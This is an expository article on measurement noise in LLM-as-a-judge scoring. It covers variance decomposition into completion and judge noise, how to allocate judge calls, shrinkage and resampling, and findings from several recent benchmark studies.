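# Noise in LLM-judge rewards: averaging, resampling and shrinkage

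## What does a judge's score measure, and what varies when it is repeated?

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Its prompt contains a question, an answer and grading instructions, and it returns a score, often on a ten-point scale, or names the better of two answers. Judges are useful because much of what language models write (a summary, a piece of legal advice, a reply to an angry customer) has no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) dates the method's dominance to the 2023 release of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn test conversations. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports that judge scores are now used to provide training signals, fill benchmark tables, decide whether a new version of a product may ship, and flag faults in systems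 already running.

A judge's score can change when the same judge grades the same answer again, or when the model under test writes a different answer to the same question. Scores used as rewards are therefore estimates. The two standard statistical remedies are averaging more scores and pulling noisy averages towards a common mean. Using either sensibly requires distinguishing the two sources of variation.

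### A shop with several instructions

Suppose a shop wants a chatbot to answer complaints about late deliveries. Its staff have written several alternative instructions for the chatbot, such as to be brief, to be warm, or to offer a refund immediately. Each instruction is a *candidate* that the shop wants to rate. To do so, the shop has to give the instruction to the chatbot with a customer's message and get a reply, called a *completion*. A second model, the *judge*, then scores the completion from 0 to 10. Since both models pick their words partly at random, the shop draws m completions for each instruction and has the judge score each completion k times.

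*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a search for the best prompt for answering law questions. For each candidate prompt, the model wrote four responses to each of 240 questions. The mean judge score determined which prompt went through to the next round.

### The score model

Write X_ijl for the score from judge call l on completion j of candidate i. It splits into four parts:

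X_ijl = μ + a_i + c_ij + e_ijl

Here μ is the group mean, the average over all candidates. The candidate effect a_i is how far candidate i's long-run score lies above or below that mean. The completion effect c_ij is how far a completion's average judge score lies above or below its candidate's long-run score, and e_ijl is the error of a single judge call. Suppose the group mean is 7 and the warm instruction is half a point better than average, so its long-run score is 7.5. The chatbot happens to write a reply without an apology, which lowers that reply's average judge score by 1.2 points to 6.3. On this call the judge gives it 7, an error of +0.7, and the shop sees only that 7.

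The split itself assumes very little. Completion effects are defined as deviations from their candidate's mean, and call errors as deviations from their completion's mean, so both average to zero. The model does assume that the draws are independent and that each level has a single variance.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| τ² | spread of true rewards: variance of a_i between candidates | 0.25 |
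| σ_C² | completion noise: variance of c_ij between completions of one candidate | 1 |
| σ_J² | judge noise: variance of e_ijl between calls on one completion | 0.5 |
| m | completions per candidate | 4 |
| k | judge calls per completion | 4 |

The values are invented for illustration. The standard deviations are 0.5 points between instructions, 1 point between replies to the same instruction, and about 0.7 points between repeated calls on the same reply. Each instruction gets 16 scores, but these are not independent measurements of the instruction because they come from only four replies.

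Models of this type come from educational testing, where several raters mark each pupil's essays. Classical test theory combines everything that disturbs a mark into one error term, whereas generalizability theory splits the error by source into rater, task and occasion (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). The closest published model for LLM judges is in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), which treats a score as a mean plus effects for the test question, the generated answer and the judge, plus a residual. With a single judge, that judge's average leniency or strictness is a constant and so is part of μ.

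The shop's test uses one customer message. Most evaluations ask many questions, so differences in question difficulty add variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, the variation between answers to one question. Data noise matters unless we care only about these particular questions. For example, if one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the difference is an unreliable guide to how they compare on questions of this kind, even if both would repeat every answer exactly. The shop's σ_C² contains only differences between replies to the same message. If each reply answered a different, randomly drawn message, σ_C² would also include differences between messages.

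To estimate σ_J², the shop must repeat its judge calls, and the judge must generate a new reply each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, pointed out that a noise floor cannot be computed from a single run, and scored everything three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because the service relaying the calls had returned stored replies, which made judge noise appear to be zero.

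### Three things a score can be about

Whether c_ij counts as noise depends on what the shop wants to know.

A judge's score may be used to estimate how good one completion is, for instance when choosing which of four drafts to send. The target is then μ + a_i + c_ij, the average score the judge would give that text. This includes the completion effect, so only the call error is noise. Lail and Markham study this kind of problem with RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge must pick the best of four given responses to a query. Because the texts are fixed, they repeat only the judge calls, making up to eight per response.

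Or the shop may want to know which instruction to install for the thousands of new replies it will send. The quantity is now μ + a_i, the *true reward*, which is the average score the candidate would get over unlimited completions and unlimited calls to the same judge. One good reply is weak evidence about the next, so the completion effect is now noise. With the values in the table, a thousand judge calls on a single reply would measure that reply's average score almost perfectly, but would still leave a variance of 1 around the instruction's true reward, four times the variance between instructions. In Anand's terms, the two questions have different objects of measurement. Earlier applications of generalizability theory to language models took the test item as the object, which measures how good the annotations are. Anand takes the system under test, because the purpose of a benchmark is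 to compare systems.

The third target is the quality that a human, or some other outside standard, would assign. The model does not include this quality. Its true reward is an average of this judge's scores, and the judge may reward the wrong things. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) shows how much a judge's preferences can differ from an outside standard. For each of several reasoning tasks, it took 20 instruction prompts of known accuracy and searched for the best one through head-to-head comparisons. When an oracle always picked the more accurate prompt, the search found the best one by the fourth round. With a language-model judge, the search reached about second place on two of the tasks, but stayed around ranks six to eight on a task called *Geometric*.

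### Noise and bias

The paper on prompt duels classifies that failure as judge noise, but an error that persists through many rounds of comparison looks more like bias, and the two call for different treatment. Noise is the part of the error that changes when the same judge grades the same text again, and it averages to zero over many calls. *Judge bias* is the error that remains. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster that is perfectly consistent because it repeats the same wrong forecast for a given day every time.

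The score model has no separate term for bias, so bias affects the existing terms. General leniency raises μ, a preference for long answers raises a_i for any instruction that produces them, and a dislike of a particular phrase lowers c_ij for the replies that contain it. One judge's scores, however many there are, cannot separate these distortions from quality, but a second judge can expose some of them. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, one judge's scores for a sample had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 over ten runs, depending on the metric, compared with 0.100 to 0.221 across three judges. When Zhu and colleagues had five models grade one another on MT-Bench, the other four judges gave Qwen 2.5 7B the lowest score of the five, while Qwen's own scores put it level with the leader. A panel's mean still contains any bias that all its members share, as Zhu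 and colleagues say of their own method.

Turning off the randomness does not remove the error. Fixing the random seed makes the judge repeat one draw from its possible scores, and that draw may be unusual, so some of the noise becomes bias. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness". It is more common to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, to zero, but the scores often still vary between calls. Lail and Markham found that averaging eight calls at temperature zero raised their judge's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, a gain that identical calls could not have produced.

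### Why judge scores are not normal

Judge scores are discrete, bounded and asymmetric, and their variance is not constant. They therefore violate the assumptions of textbook versions of the score model, which usually give each term a normal distribution with the same variance everywhere.

Each score is a whole number. Lail and Markham describe a judge as a probability distribution over the integers from 1 to 10, with each call drawing one score from it. If a completion's average score is 7.5, its scores must vary, with a variance of at least 0.25, because no single call can return 7.5. A completion that averages exactly 7 may get a 7 every time. Whole-number scores also produce ties. On RewardBench 2, the tie rate was 20.4% with one call per response and 4.5% with the mean of eight calls.

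The ties matter when choosing how to reduce the distribution to a single score. Many pipelines take the mode, the most probable score. If one reply gets a 7 in 60% of calls and an 8 in the rest, and another gets a 7 in 60% and a 6 in the rest, both have a mode of 7, but their means are 7.4 and 6.6. The true reward is also a mean. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally proves that the mode loses information in this way, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the mean of the distribution consistently beat the mode, which produced more ties than any other method compared.

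Many judges also give scores that cluster near the top of the scale. The main judge in Ayyagari's study gave MT-Bench answers an average of 9.58 out of 10. The clustering depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which used judges on solutions to research-level mathematics, two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave scores concentrated near 10. If a reply averages 9.6, a single call can score it at most 0.4 above that average but several points below it, so the errors are lopsided. Real differences in quality between good candidates also produce smaller differences in score.

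Finally, the variance differs between questions. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two judges 29 questions, each with two fixed answers, and asked each judge 50 times per question which answer was better. On some questions every verdict agreed; on one, 56% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. These verdicts are choices between answers, not scores, but scores behave similarly enough that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives every question its own error variance and works with the average. σ_J² and σ_C² are best read as averages too. For example, an instruction that prescribes a fixed template will have a completion variance close to zero, whatever value the table lists.

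These departures do less harm to averaging than to methods that assume a bell curve, such as reading two standard deviations as a 95% interval, or equal variances, such as correcting every candidate by the same proportion. For averaging, the variance arithmetic of Zhu and colleagues requires only that the terms be independent and have finite variances, and their distributions can have any shape.

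### Shrinkage and resampling

Suppose the refund instruction averages 8 in a group whose mean is 7. It may be very good, or it may be ordinary and have drawn four lucky replies, but most likely it is somewhat good and somewhat lucky. Shrinkage replaces the observed average with a value between it and the group mean. The larger the noise is relative to the spread of true rewards, the closer that value is to the group mean. This is meant to reduce the average error over the whole group, but it reduces the lead of a truly outstanding instruction as well as that of a lucky one. In work on benchmarks, a version of this idea is called partial pooling, which Zhu and colleagues mention as a method for evaluations with little data.

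"Resampling" can mean three different operations. *Re-judging* makes new judge calls on the same completions, as Yagubyan did. *Regeneration* draws new completions and has the judge score them. This is close to what Miller means by resampling, which is asking the model the same question several times. The *bootstrap*, which Efron introduced in 1979, draws repeatedly, with replacement, from scores already collected and uses the variation between these samples to estimate the uncertainty of the original result. It makes no new model calls, so Yagubyan's 10,000 iterations of "bootstrap resampling" involved no new judgments. A bootstrap also captures variation only among the units it draws. Lail and Markham drew 2,000 times from their test examples, and they warn that the resulting intervals leave out how much the scores would change if someone ran the judge again on another day.

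## How do judge noise and completion noise combine in an average?

The shop rates an instruction by averaging all the scores its replies receive. With m replies and k judge calls on each, the score model makes that average

X̄_i = μ + a_i + c̄_i + ē_i

where c̄_i is the mean of the m completion effects and ē_i is the mean of the mk call errors. The first two terms add up to the instruction's true reward. The other two are noise, and the variance of their sum is the noise variance V.

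### Deriving the noise variance

The law of total variance splits a variance into two parts by conditioning on something that varies. Conditioning on the replies that the chatbot happened to write gives

V = Var(E[X̄_i | replies]) + E[Var(X̄_i | replies)]

The first term is the variance that would remain with unlimited judge calls on each reply. The call errors would average out and leave μ + a_i + c̄_i, which differs from one set of replies to the next only through c̄_i. The m completion effects are independent and each has variance σ_C², so their sum has variance mσ_C². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves σ_C²/m.

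The second term is the variance that remains when the replies stay the same and only the judge calls change. It is the variance of a mean of mk independent errors, which by the same arithmetic is σ_J²/(mk). Together:

V = σ_C²/m + σ_J²/(mk)

The number of judge calls per reply, k, appears only in the second term, so increasing k cannot bring V below σ_C²/m. For four replies this floor is 0.25, as large as the spread of true rewards between the shop's instructions.

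Miller describes the same kind of floor for benchmarks in which a model answers each question several times. In his example, answers are right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Using two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the benchmark score by a third, and using four cuts it by half. Adding more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

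### Three ways to spend 16 judge calls

Suppose the shop can afford 16 judge calls per instruction.

| Replies (m) | Calls per reply (k) | σ_C²/m | σ_J²/(mk) | V | Standard error (√V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.031 | 1.031 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.31 |

Judge noise contributes the same amount in every row because every row has 16 judge calls, so the improvement comes entirely from the larger number of replies.

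If only the number of judge calls is limited, one call per completion is the best plan for any values of the two variances. Zhu and colleagues similarly conclude that it is better to give each judge on a panel a fresh answer than to have the whole panel score one answer. The advantage disappears if completion noise is zero, as they estimated for two of their five models on MT-Bench.

### How many independent scores are 16 scores worth?

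Two scores for the same reply share its completion effect, so they are correlated. The correlation is the shared part of the variance divided by the whole:

ρ = σ_C²/(σ_C² + σ_J²) = 1/1.5 = 2/3

For n scores with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], a formula that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses for human votes on chatbot answers. With four calls on one reply, the bracket is 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 3. The mean of the four scores is therefore three times as variable as the mean of four independent scores, meaning scores from four separate replies. The same factor applies to the whole set of 16, so the effective number of scores is

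mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 16/3 ≈ 5.3

Averaging sixteen judge calls on a single reply reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.5 independent scores. With unlimited calls on that reply, the equivalent number of independent scores would be 1/ρ, which also rounds to 1.5.

Ignoring the correlation makes the average look much more precise than it is. If the shop divides the standard deviation of its 16 scores by √16, it will typically get a standard error of about 0.29, when the true value is 0.53. Averaging the four scores for each reply first, then treating the four averages as the data, fixes this. The variance of those averages divided by four is an unbiased estimate of V, although a rough one with so few replies. The shop can compute it without knowing σ_C² or σ_J². Miller recommends the same step for repeated answers to a question. He also found a similar correlation in DROP, a reading test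 with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

### When completions cost more than judge calls

A completion is not free, and a long one can cost far more than a judge call. Let c_G be the cost of generating a completion and c_J the cost of one judge call. Each completion then costs c_G + kc_J in total, and a budget B buys m = B/(c_G + kc_J) of them. Substituting this into V gives

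V = (σ_C² + σ_J²/k)(c_G + kc_J)/B

When the brackets are multiplied out, two terms depend on k. One is kσ_C²c_J, which grows because money spent on extra calls no longer buys completions. The other is σ_J²c_G/k, which shrinks as the extra calls average out judge noise. Setting the derivative to zero shows that their sum is smallest when they are equal:

k* = √(σ_J² c_G / (σ_C² c_J))

If a judge call costs one unit and a reply costs eight, k* = √(0.5 × 8) = 2. For 180 units, the shop can have 20 replies judged once (V = 0.075), 18 judged twice (0.069) or 15 judged four times (0.075). These values of V differ little, so rough guesses at the costs and variances are good enough. k* does not depend on the budget, so a shop with more money should buy more replies and keep the number of calls per reply the same.

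The rule is much older than language models, and both *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) and *Reliability and Identifiability in Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) cite Cochran's 1977 treatment of two-stage sampling. The first paper applies the rule to programs that implement a research idea and the random seeds used to run them. The second adds that when k* is not a whole number, the best choice is one of the two whole numbers next to it. A second judge call helps only if k*² is above 2, which for the shop means that a reply has to cost more than four judge calls.

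*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the rule to coding benchmarks, where the choice is between adding new problems and running the model again on existing ones. The variance between runs on one problem was 0.28 times the variance between problems, and the paper concludes that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. Above that cost, the formula's optimal number of runs per problem exceeds one. But runs come in whole numbers, so a second run lowers the variance for a fixed budget only when a problem costs more than about seven runs.

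A better reason to repeat, according to the study, is that the components of the variance cannot be estimated from single runs. Likewise, if the shop had 16 replies judged once each, it could estimate V but not the judge's share of it.

### Adding more test prompts

So far the shop has tested its instructions on one customer message. To find out how they handle complaints in general, it has to draw n messages and collect m replies to each, with k judge calls per reply. If an instruction's average score varies between messages with variance σ_P², the noise variance of its overall average is

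σ_P²/n + σ_C²/(nm) + σ_J²/(nmk)

Zhu and colleagues prove this formula, with a further term for differences between judges. Using more messages reduces every term, whereas using more replies per message leaves the first term unchanged. If messages are easy to get, one reply to each of 16 messages is better than four replies to each of four messages.

The shop can remove much of σ_P² when it compares instructions. Part of a message's effect is common to all instructions. For example, an incoherent message lowers every score. The rest is specific to an instruction, as when a customer demands a refund and one instruction includes a refund offer. If the shop tests every instruction on the same messages, the common part shifts every average and the group mean by the same amount. It cancels from the difference between any two instructions and from each instruction's deviation from the group mean,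 which shrinkage adjusts. The specific part does not cancel, so the shop has to add its variance, divided by n, to V.

Suppose the common part has variance 0.6 and the specific part 0.2, and the shop uses 16 messages, with one reply per message and one judge call per reply. The difference between two instructions has variance 2 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.5)/16 = 0.29 if each instruction gets its own messages, and 2 × (0.2 + 1 + 0.5)/16 = 0.21 if they share them. In Miller's notation, sharing messages reduces the variance by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two candidates' average scores on the same question.

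Wang found that when two language models answer the same questions on an automatically scored benchmark, the remaining noise in the comparison typically comes mostly from their answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models is about 6% with separate questions and one answer per question. Using the same questions for both models reduces it to 4%, as does keeping the questions separate but averaging many answers per question. Doing both reduces it to 1–2%.

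### Giving more calls to the texts that need them

All these designs give every completion the same number of judge calls, which wastes repeated calls on texts that get the same score every time. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of calls among a fixed set of prompts and responses. If the judge variance σ_i² of each text is known, the next call goes to the text with the largest σ_i²/n_i, where n_i is the number of calls it has had so far. The number of calls ends up proportional to the variance, so all the means are about equally precise. When the variances are unknown, as they are in practice, the paper's ROBIN-HOOD algorithm starts with the same number of calls on every text, estimates the variances from these, and then applies the rule with an upper confidence limit in place of each variance. Using the upper limit means that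 texts whose first few scores agreed by luck can still get more calls.

Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. They collected 30 ratings of each response from each of two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, on four attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, and simulated further judge calls by drawing at random from those 30. They measured the largest error over all the responses. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.413 with equal allocation and 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD. With equal allocation, it was still 0.291 after 100,000 calls.

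Saha and colleagues conclude that their method, ROBIN-HOOD, needs about half as many calls as equal allocation for the same accuracy. Their results support this only roughly. ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 calls beat equal allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute, and lost in the other four. The budget was also generous, at 50 calls per response, of which the opening round used about 20. The length of that round depends on a setting they tuned, and when it was ten times as large, the advantage had almost vanished by 50,000 calls.

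The best way to divide judge calls among texts also depends on which error matters. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. Its solution implies that the number of calls for each text should be proportional to the judge variance if the aim is to limit the largest error, but to the standard deviation if the aim is to keep the total squared error small. A text with four times the judge variance of another would get four times as many calls under the first aim and twice as many under the second.

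For rating instructions, none of this can help much, because it reduces only judge noise. With four replies and four calls on each, judge noise contributes 0.031 to a V of 0.281, so even a perfectly consistent judge would lower V by only 11%.

### Averaging repeated scores on RewardBench 2

Repeated calls can help much more when the aim is to score particular texts, as on RewardBench 2. Most queries in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. Lail and Markham used 1,753 of these examples, covering factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, precise instructions and safety. Their judge scored each response separately, and they counted an example as correct only if the correct response had a higher mean score than every other response.

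They tested averaging alongside a change to the judge's prompt. The new prompt contained one extra sentence about what mattered in that category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. The results for GPT-5.4 as judge were:

| | One call | Mean of eight calls | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 71.7% | 81.5% | 9.8 points |
| Prompt with extra sentence | 74.7% | 83.6% | 8.9 points |
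| Gain from the prompt | 3.0 points | 2.1 points | |

Averaging accounts for most of the combined gain of 11.9 points, and it is the only one of the two changes that reduces noise. The extra sentence in the prompt barely changed the variability of repeated scores, with an average standard deviation of 0.31 compared with 0.32. It did change the scores' long-run averages, so changing the prompt is in effect switching to a different judge.

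Lail and Markham's headline gain of 13.5 points, to 85.8%, also includes a change of model. It compares Claude Haiku 4.5, using both averaging and the extra sentence, with a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku reached 84.8% with averaging alone, so the extra sentence added one point.

Counting ties as errors probably exaggerates the benefit of averaging, because averaging cut the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the correct response and one wrong one, breaking ties at random would have given about 82% accuracy with one call and 84% with eight. Random tie-breaking helps less when a tie involves more responses, or only wrong ones, so the real gain from averaging with ties broken at random is probably larger than these two points.

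Most of the improvement came from the first few calls. Accuracy with the original prompt was 77.3% with two calls and 79.4% with four, roughly as expected if judge variance falls as 1/k. Eight calls cost only five times as much as one because the service charged once for reading the prompt and response. That reading cost belongs in c_G in the allocation formula, since it is paid once per completion. The fivefold total implies that reading makes up about 43% of the cost of a single call. If the shop's judge were priced the same way, k* would rise from 2 to about 2.7.

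Lail and Markham also tried varying the number of calls to an expensive model according to the variance of a cheaper model's scores. With an average of at most two expensive calls per response, this reached 74.9% accuracy on held-out examples at 1.6 times the cost of the single-call baseline. Averaging eight calls to the cheaper model reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost. The cheaper model's variance was a weak guide to the expensive model's, with a correlation of 0.42, whereas Saha and colleagues estimated each variance from about 20 calls to the judge they were using. Saha and colleagues also had a different goal, reducing estimation error, which a more precise score always does. A more precise score improves accuracy on RewardBench 2 only if it changes which of the four responses comes first.

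## How large are the two kinds of noise in practice?

Of six recent studies that repeated completions or judge calls, only *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) repeated both, so only it can separate completion noise from judge noise. Yagubyan, Ayyagari, *MÖVE* and *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) kept the completions fixed and repeated only the judging, so their results contain no completion noise. Wang generated new completions but scored them automatically, so those results contain no judge noise.

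### Three sets of answers, each judged three times

The Office Comprehension Benchmark tests how well chatbots answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Its harder part has 120 questions, each with about 45 claims that a good answer should make. Three judge models check every claim separately, and the majority decides whether the answer makes it. A chatbot's score is the percentage of the 5,414 claims that its answers make. Shaik and colleagues collected three full sets of answers from each of three chatbots and had the judge models check each set three times.

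| Chatbot | Standard deviation between answer sets | Standard deviation between judgings of one set | Completion noise divided by judge noise (variances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.45 points | 0.15 points | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 points | 0.15 points | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 points | 0.18 points | 3.9 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The paper labels its columns "Var", but they contain standard deviations in percentage points. It reports that response noise is 1.6 to 3.1 times judge noise, or 2.6 to 9.6 times when measured as variance.

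Those ratios are also slightly too high, because the first column still contains some judge noise. That column must describe the averages of the three judgings of each set, since only then do the paper's standard deviations over all nine runs match the other figures. The variance of these averages is σ_C² + σ_J²/3. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, subtracting a third of the judge variance leaves 0.45² − 0.15²/3 = 0.195, which is 8.7 times 0.15². The shop can use the same subtraction. With four judge calls per reply, the variance between its reply averages should be about 1 + 0.5/4 = 1.125, of which 0.125 is judge noise.

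Three answer sets are too few to estimate a variance precisely. If the three chatbots share one true ratio, pooling them gives an estimate of about 5, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.3 to 27 (assuming normal errors). The individual ratios are even less certain. Gemini's rises from 3.9 to about 20 when the same nine runs are scored by weighting every question equally instead of every claim.

Even so, completion noise was probably the larger of the two here, and Shaik and colleagues recommend spending money on new answers before repeated judging. At a ratio of 5, a second judging is worthwhile under the allocation rule only if generating an answer costs more than ten times as much as judging it. An answer is unlikely to cost that much on this benchmark, where judging one takes about 135 judge calls.

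Two features of the design could make the ratio higher than it would be elsewhere. The majority vote removes some judge noise before anyone measures it. The answers also came from public chat websites over about six weeks, so any change a company made to its product between two sets would count as completion noise.

### Repeated scores for the same answer

Yagubyan's two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, also scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, at temperature 1. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between texts rather than between repeated scores of the same text. It was 0.575 for GPT-4o mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1 mini, so repeated calls accounted for about 42% and 23% of the variance.

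In a pooled analysis of both judges, 44.7% of the variance is within questions, a standard deviation of 0.60 points. This is hard to reconcile with the intraclass correlations, because a pooled share should lie between the two judges' shares, and 44.7% is higher than both. The most likely explanation is that the pooled analysis groups scores by question, so differences between each question's two answers or two judges count as noise. If so, the judge noise itself is probably smaller than 0.60 points. The shop's invented figure is 0.7, and Lail and Markham measured 0.31 with a newer judge.

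Yagubyan attributes the variance between questions to differences in quality. But the texts answered different questions, so the variance also includes differences in how generously the judge scores each kind of question. The intraclass correlation therefore can't be used as ρ, the correlation between two scores for one reply, in the formula for the effective number of scores. That ρ is measured across replies to the same message, and the study had only one answer per model to each question.

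*MÖVE* also used GPT-4o mini as its judge, but at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Scores across its ten repeated runs had a standard deviation equivalent to about half a point on a ten-point scale. Averaging over the 200 answers judged for each task removed most of this variation, and the 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

That is still wide enough to matter when many models have similar scores. *MÖVE* ranks 39 models with summarisation scores from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbouring models are about 0.008 apart on average. It recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

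### Why temperature zero does not remove judge noise

Identical calls to a model can return different text even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities can change slightly between calls because computers round the numbers they add, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ.

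Ayyagari names this as one probable cause. Another is that some models send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, and the choice of subnetwork can depend on other users' requests. A third is differences in hardware. The study measured the effects of the variation but did not test these causes.

Ayyagari used four judges at temperature zero on answers from ten models. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, the judge scored each answer separately, and Ayyagari then checked which of two models had the higher score. Ayyagari repeated every judgment ten times. The flip rate is the proportion of pairs of runs with different results, including changes to or from a tie.

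| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The judges differed mainly in how many comparisons they gave different verdicts on across runs. Gemini's ten runs were not unanimous on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. For every judge, 34% to 40% of run pairs disagreed on the comparisons where its verdicts varied.

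All these rates are lower bounds, because the platform may have returned some stored replies. This could partly explain Haiku's very low rates. All four judges ran on one platform, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from how the platform runs them.

Yagubyan found that lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The flip rate here is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, so it is not comparable with the rates in the table. If a judge chooses one answer 90% of the time, the flip rate is 10%, but 18% of pairs of verdicts disagree.

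The flips that remained at temperature zero may also come from the judge's preference for one position. The study randomised the order of the two answers from trial to trial, so a deterministic judge that always prefers the first answer would appear to flip about half the time. One question did have a flip rate of 50% at temperature zero. The study attributes the remaining flips to the way the provider runs the model, but its design can't distinguish between the two causes.

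### Why most flips cancel out in a ranking

Although Gemini changed many individual verdicts, its ranking of the ten models hardly changed. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. No model went from winning most of its comparisons with the reference to losing most of them, or the reverse.

This happens because some verdicts flip in the model's favour and others against it, so most of the effect cancels in the average. If a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, the variance of one verdict over repeated runs is at most half its flip rate, or about 0.025 on average for Gemini on Arena-Hard. A model's win rate averages 500 verdicts, so its variance is at most 0.025/500, which gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.7 percentage points. Drawing a new set of 500 prompts would change the win rate more, with a standard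 deviation of about 2.2 points for a model that wins half its comparisons.

Ayyagari confirmed this with a bootstrap of the Arena-Hard results. When the bootstrap redrew only the prompts, with judge noise averaged out, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking were too close to separate. Adding judge noise did not change that number.

Even after cancellation, judge noise can reverse the order of two models whose scores are close. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. By the same arithmetic, judge noise gives the difference a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points, so their order should reverse in about a third of runs, and it reversed in four of ten.

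A low flip rate also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Haiku flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, but its top five changed in at least 36% of run pairs because two models were almost tied for fifth place. Sonnet 4.5 was even less stable, with a different top three in at least 51% of run pairs.

### Prompt wording, answer order and repeated calls

A judge's verdict may also change when someone rewords its prompt or swaps the two answers. Feng and colleagues used more than a million judgments to separate these effects from the noise of repeated calls. They combined every wording with both orders and made several calls for each combination. They measured total disagreement as the probability that two verdicts on the same pair of answers differ when the wording, order and call are drawn anew for each verdict. This probability divides exactly into parts for wording, order, the interaction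 between them, and repeated calls.

The largest source of disagreement depended on the judge. In a comparison of four judges on 50 pairs of answers with six wordings, variation between repeated calls accounted for 76.3% of the disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88.5% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the order of the answers had the largest estimated effect. Haiku's low flip rates across repeated runs don't rule out an order effect, because Ayyagari always showed the reference answer first.

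Measuring the effect of wording requires a subtraction like the one for the Office benchmark, because with only a few calls per wording, two wordings can give different results by chance. Feng and colleagues checked this by treating identical prompts as if they were different wordings. With two calls for each combination, the uncorrected estimate for Qwen was 0.041, although the true effect was zero. Subtracting the expected contribution of call noise changed the estimate to −0.005.

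The correction can change which model appears more sensitive to wording. It reduced Qwen's estimate from 0.025 to 0.005, while Gemma 3's fell only from 0.019 to 0.018.

They also found that lowering the temperature replaces some call noise with dependence on wording. For Qwen, on 40 pairs of answers with 48 wordings, going from temperature 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35.4% to 0.6%, but raised the part due to wording from 0.011 to 0.054.

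A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that at temperature 1, one wording makes the judge choose answer A 73% of the time and another makes it choose A 27% of the time. Two calls with the same wording disagree 39% of the time. At temperature 0.2, the probabilities become 99.3% and 0.7%, so two calls with the same wording disagree only about 1% of the time. But if the wording is drawn at random for each call, two verdicts disagree half the time at either temperature. Someone who uses a single wording at temperature 0.2 therefore gets very consistent verdicts that depend almost entirely on which wording they chose. More calls with the same wording can average out the noise at temperature 1, but they can't correct for the choice of wording.

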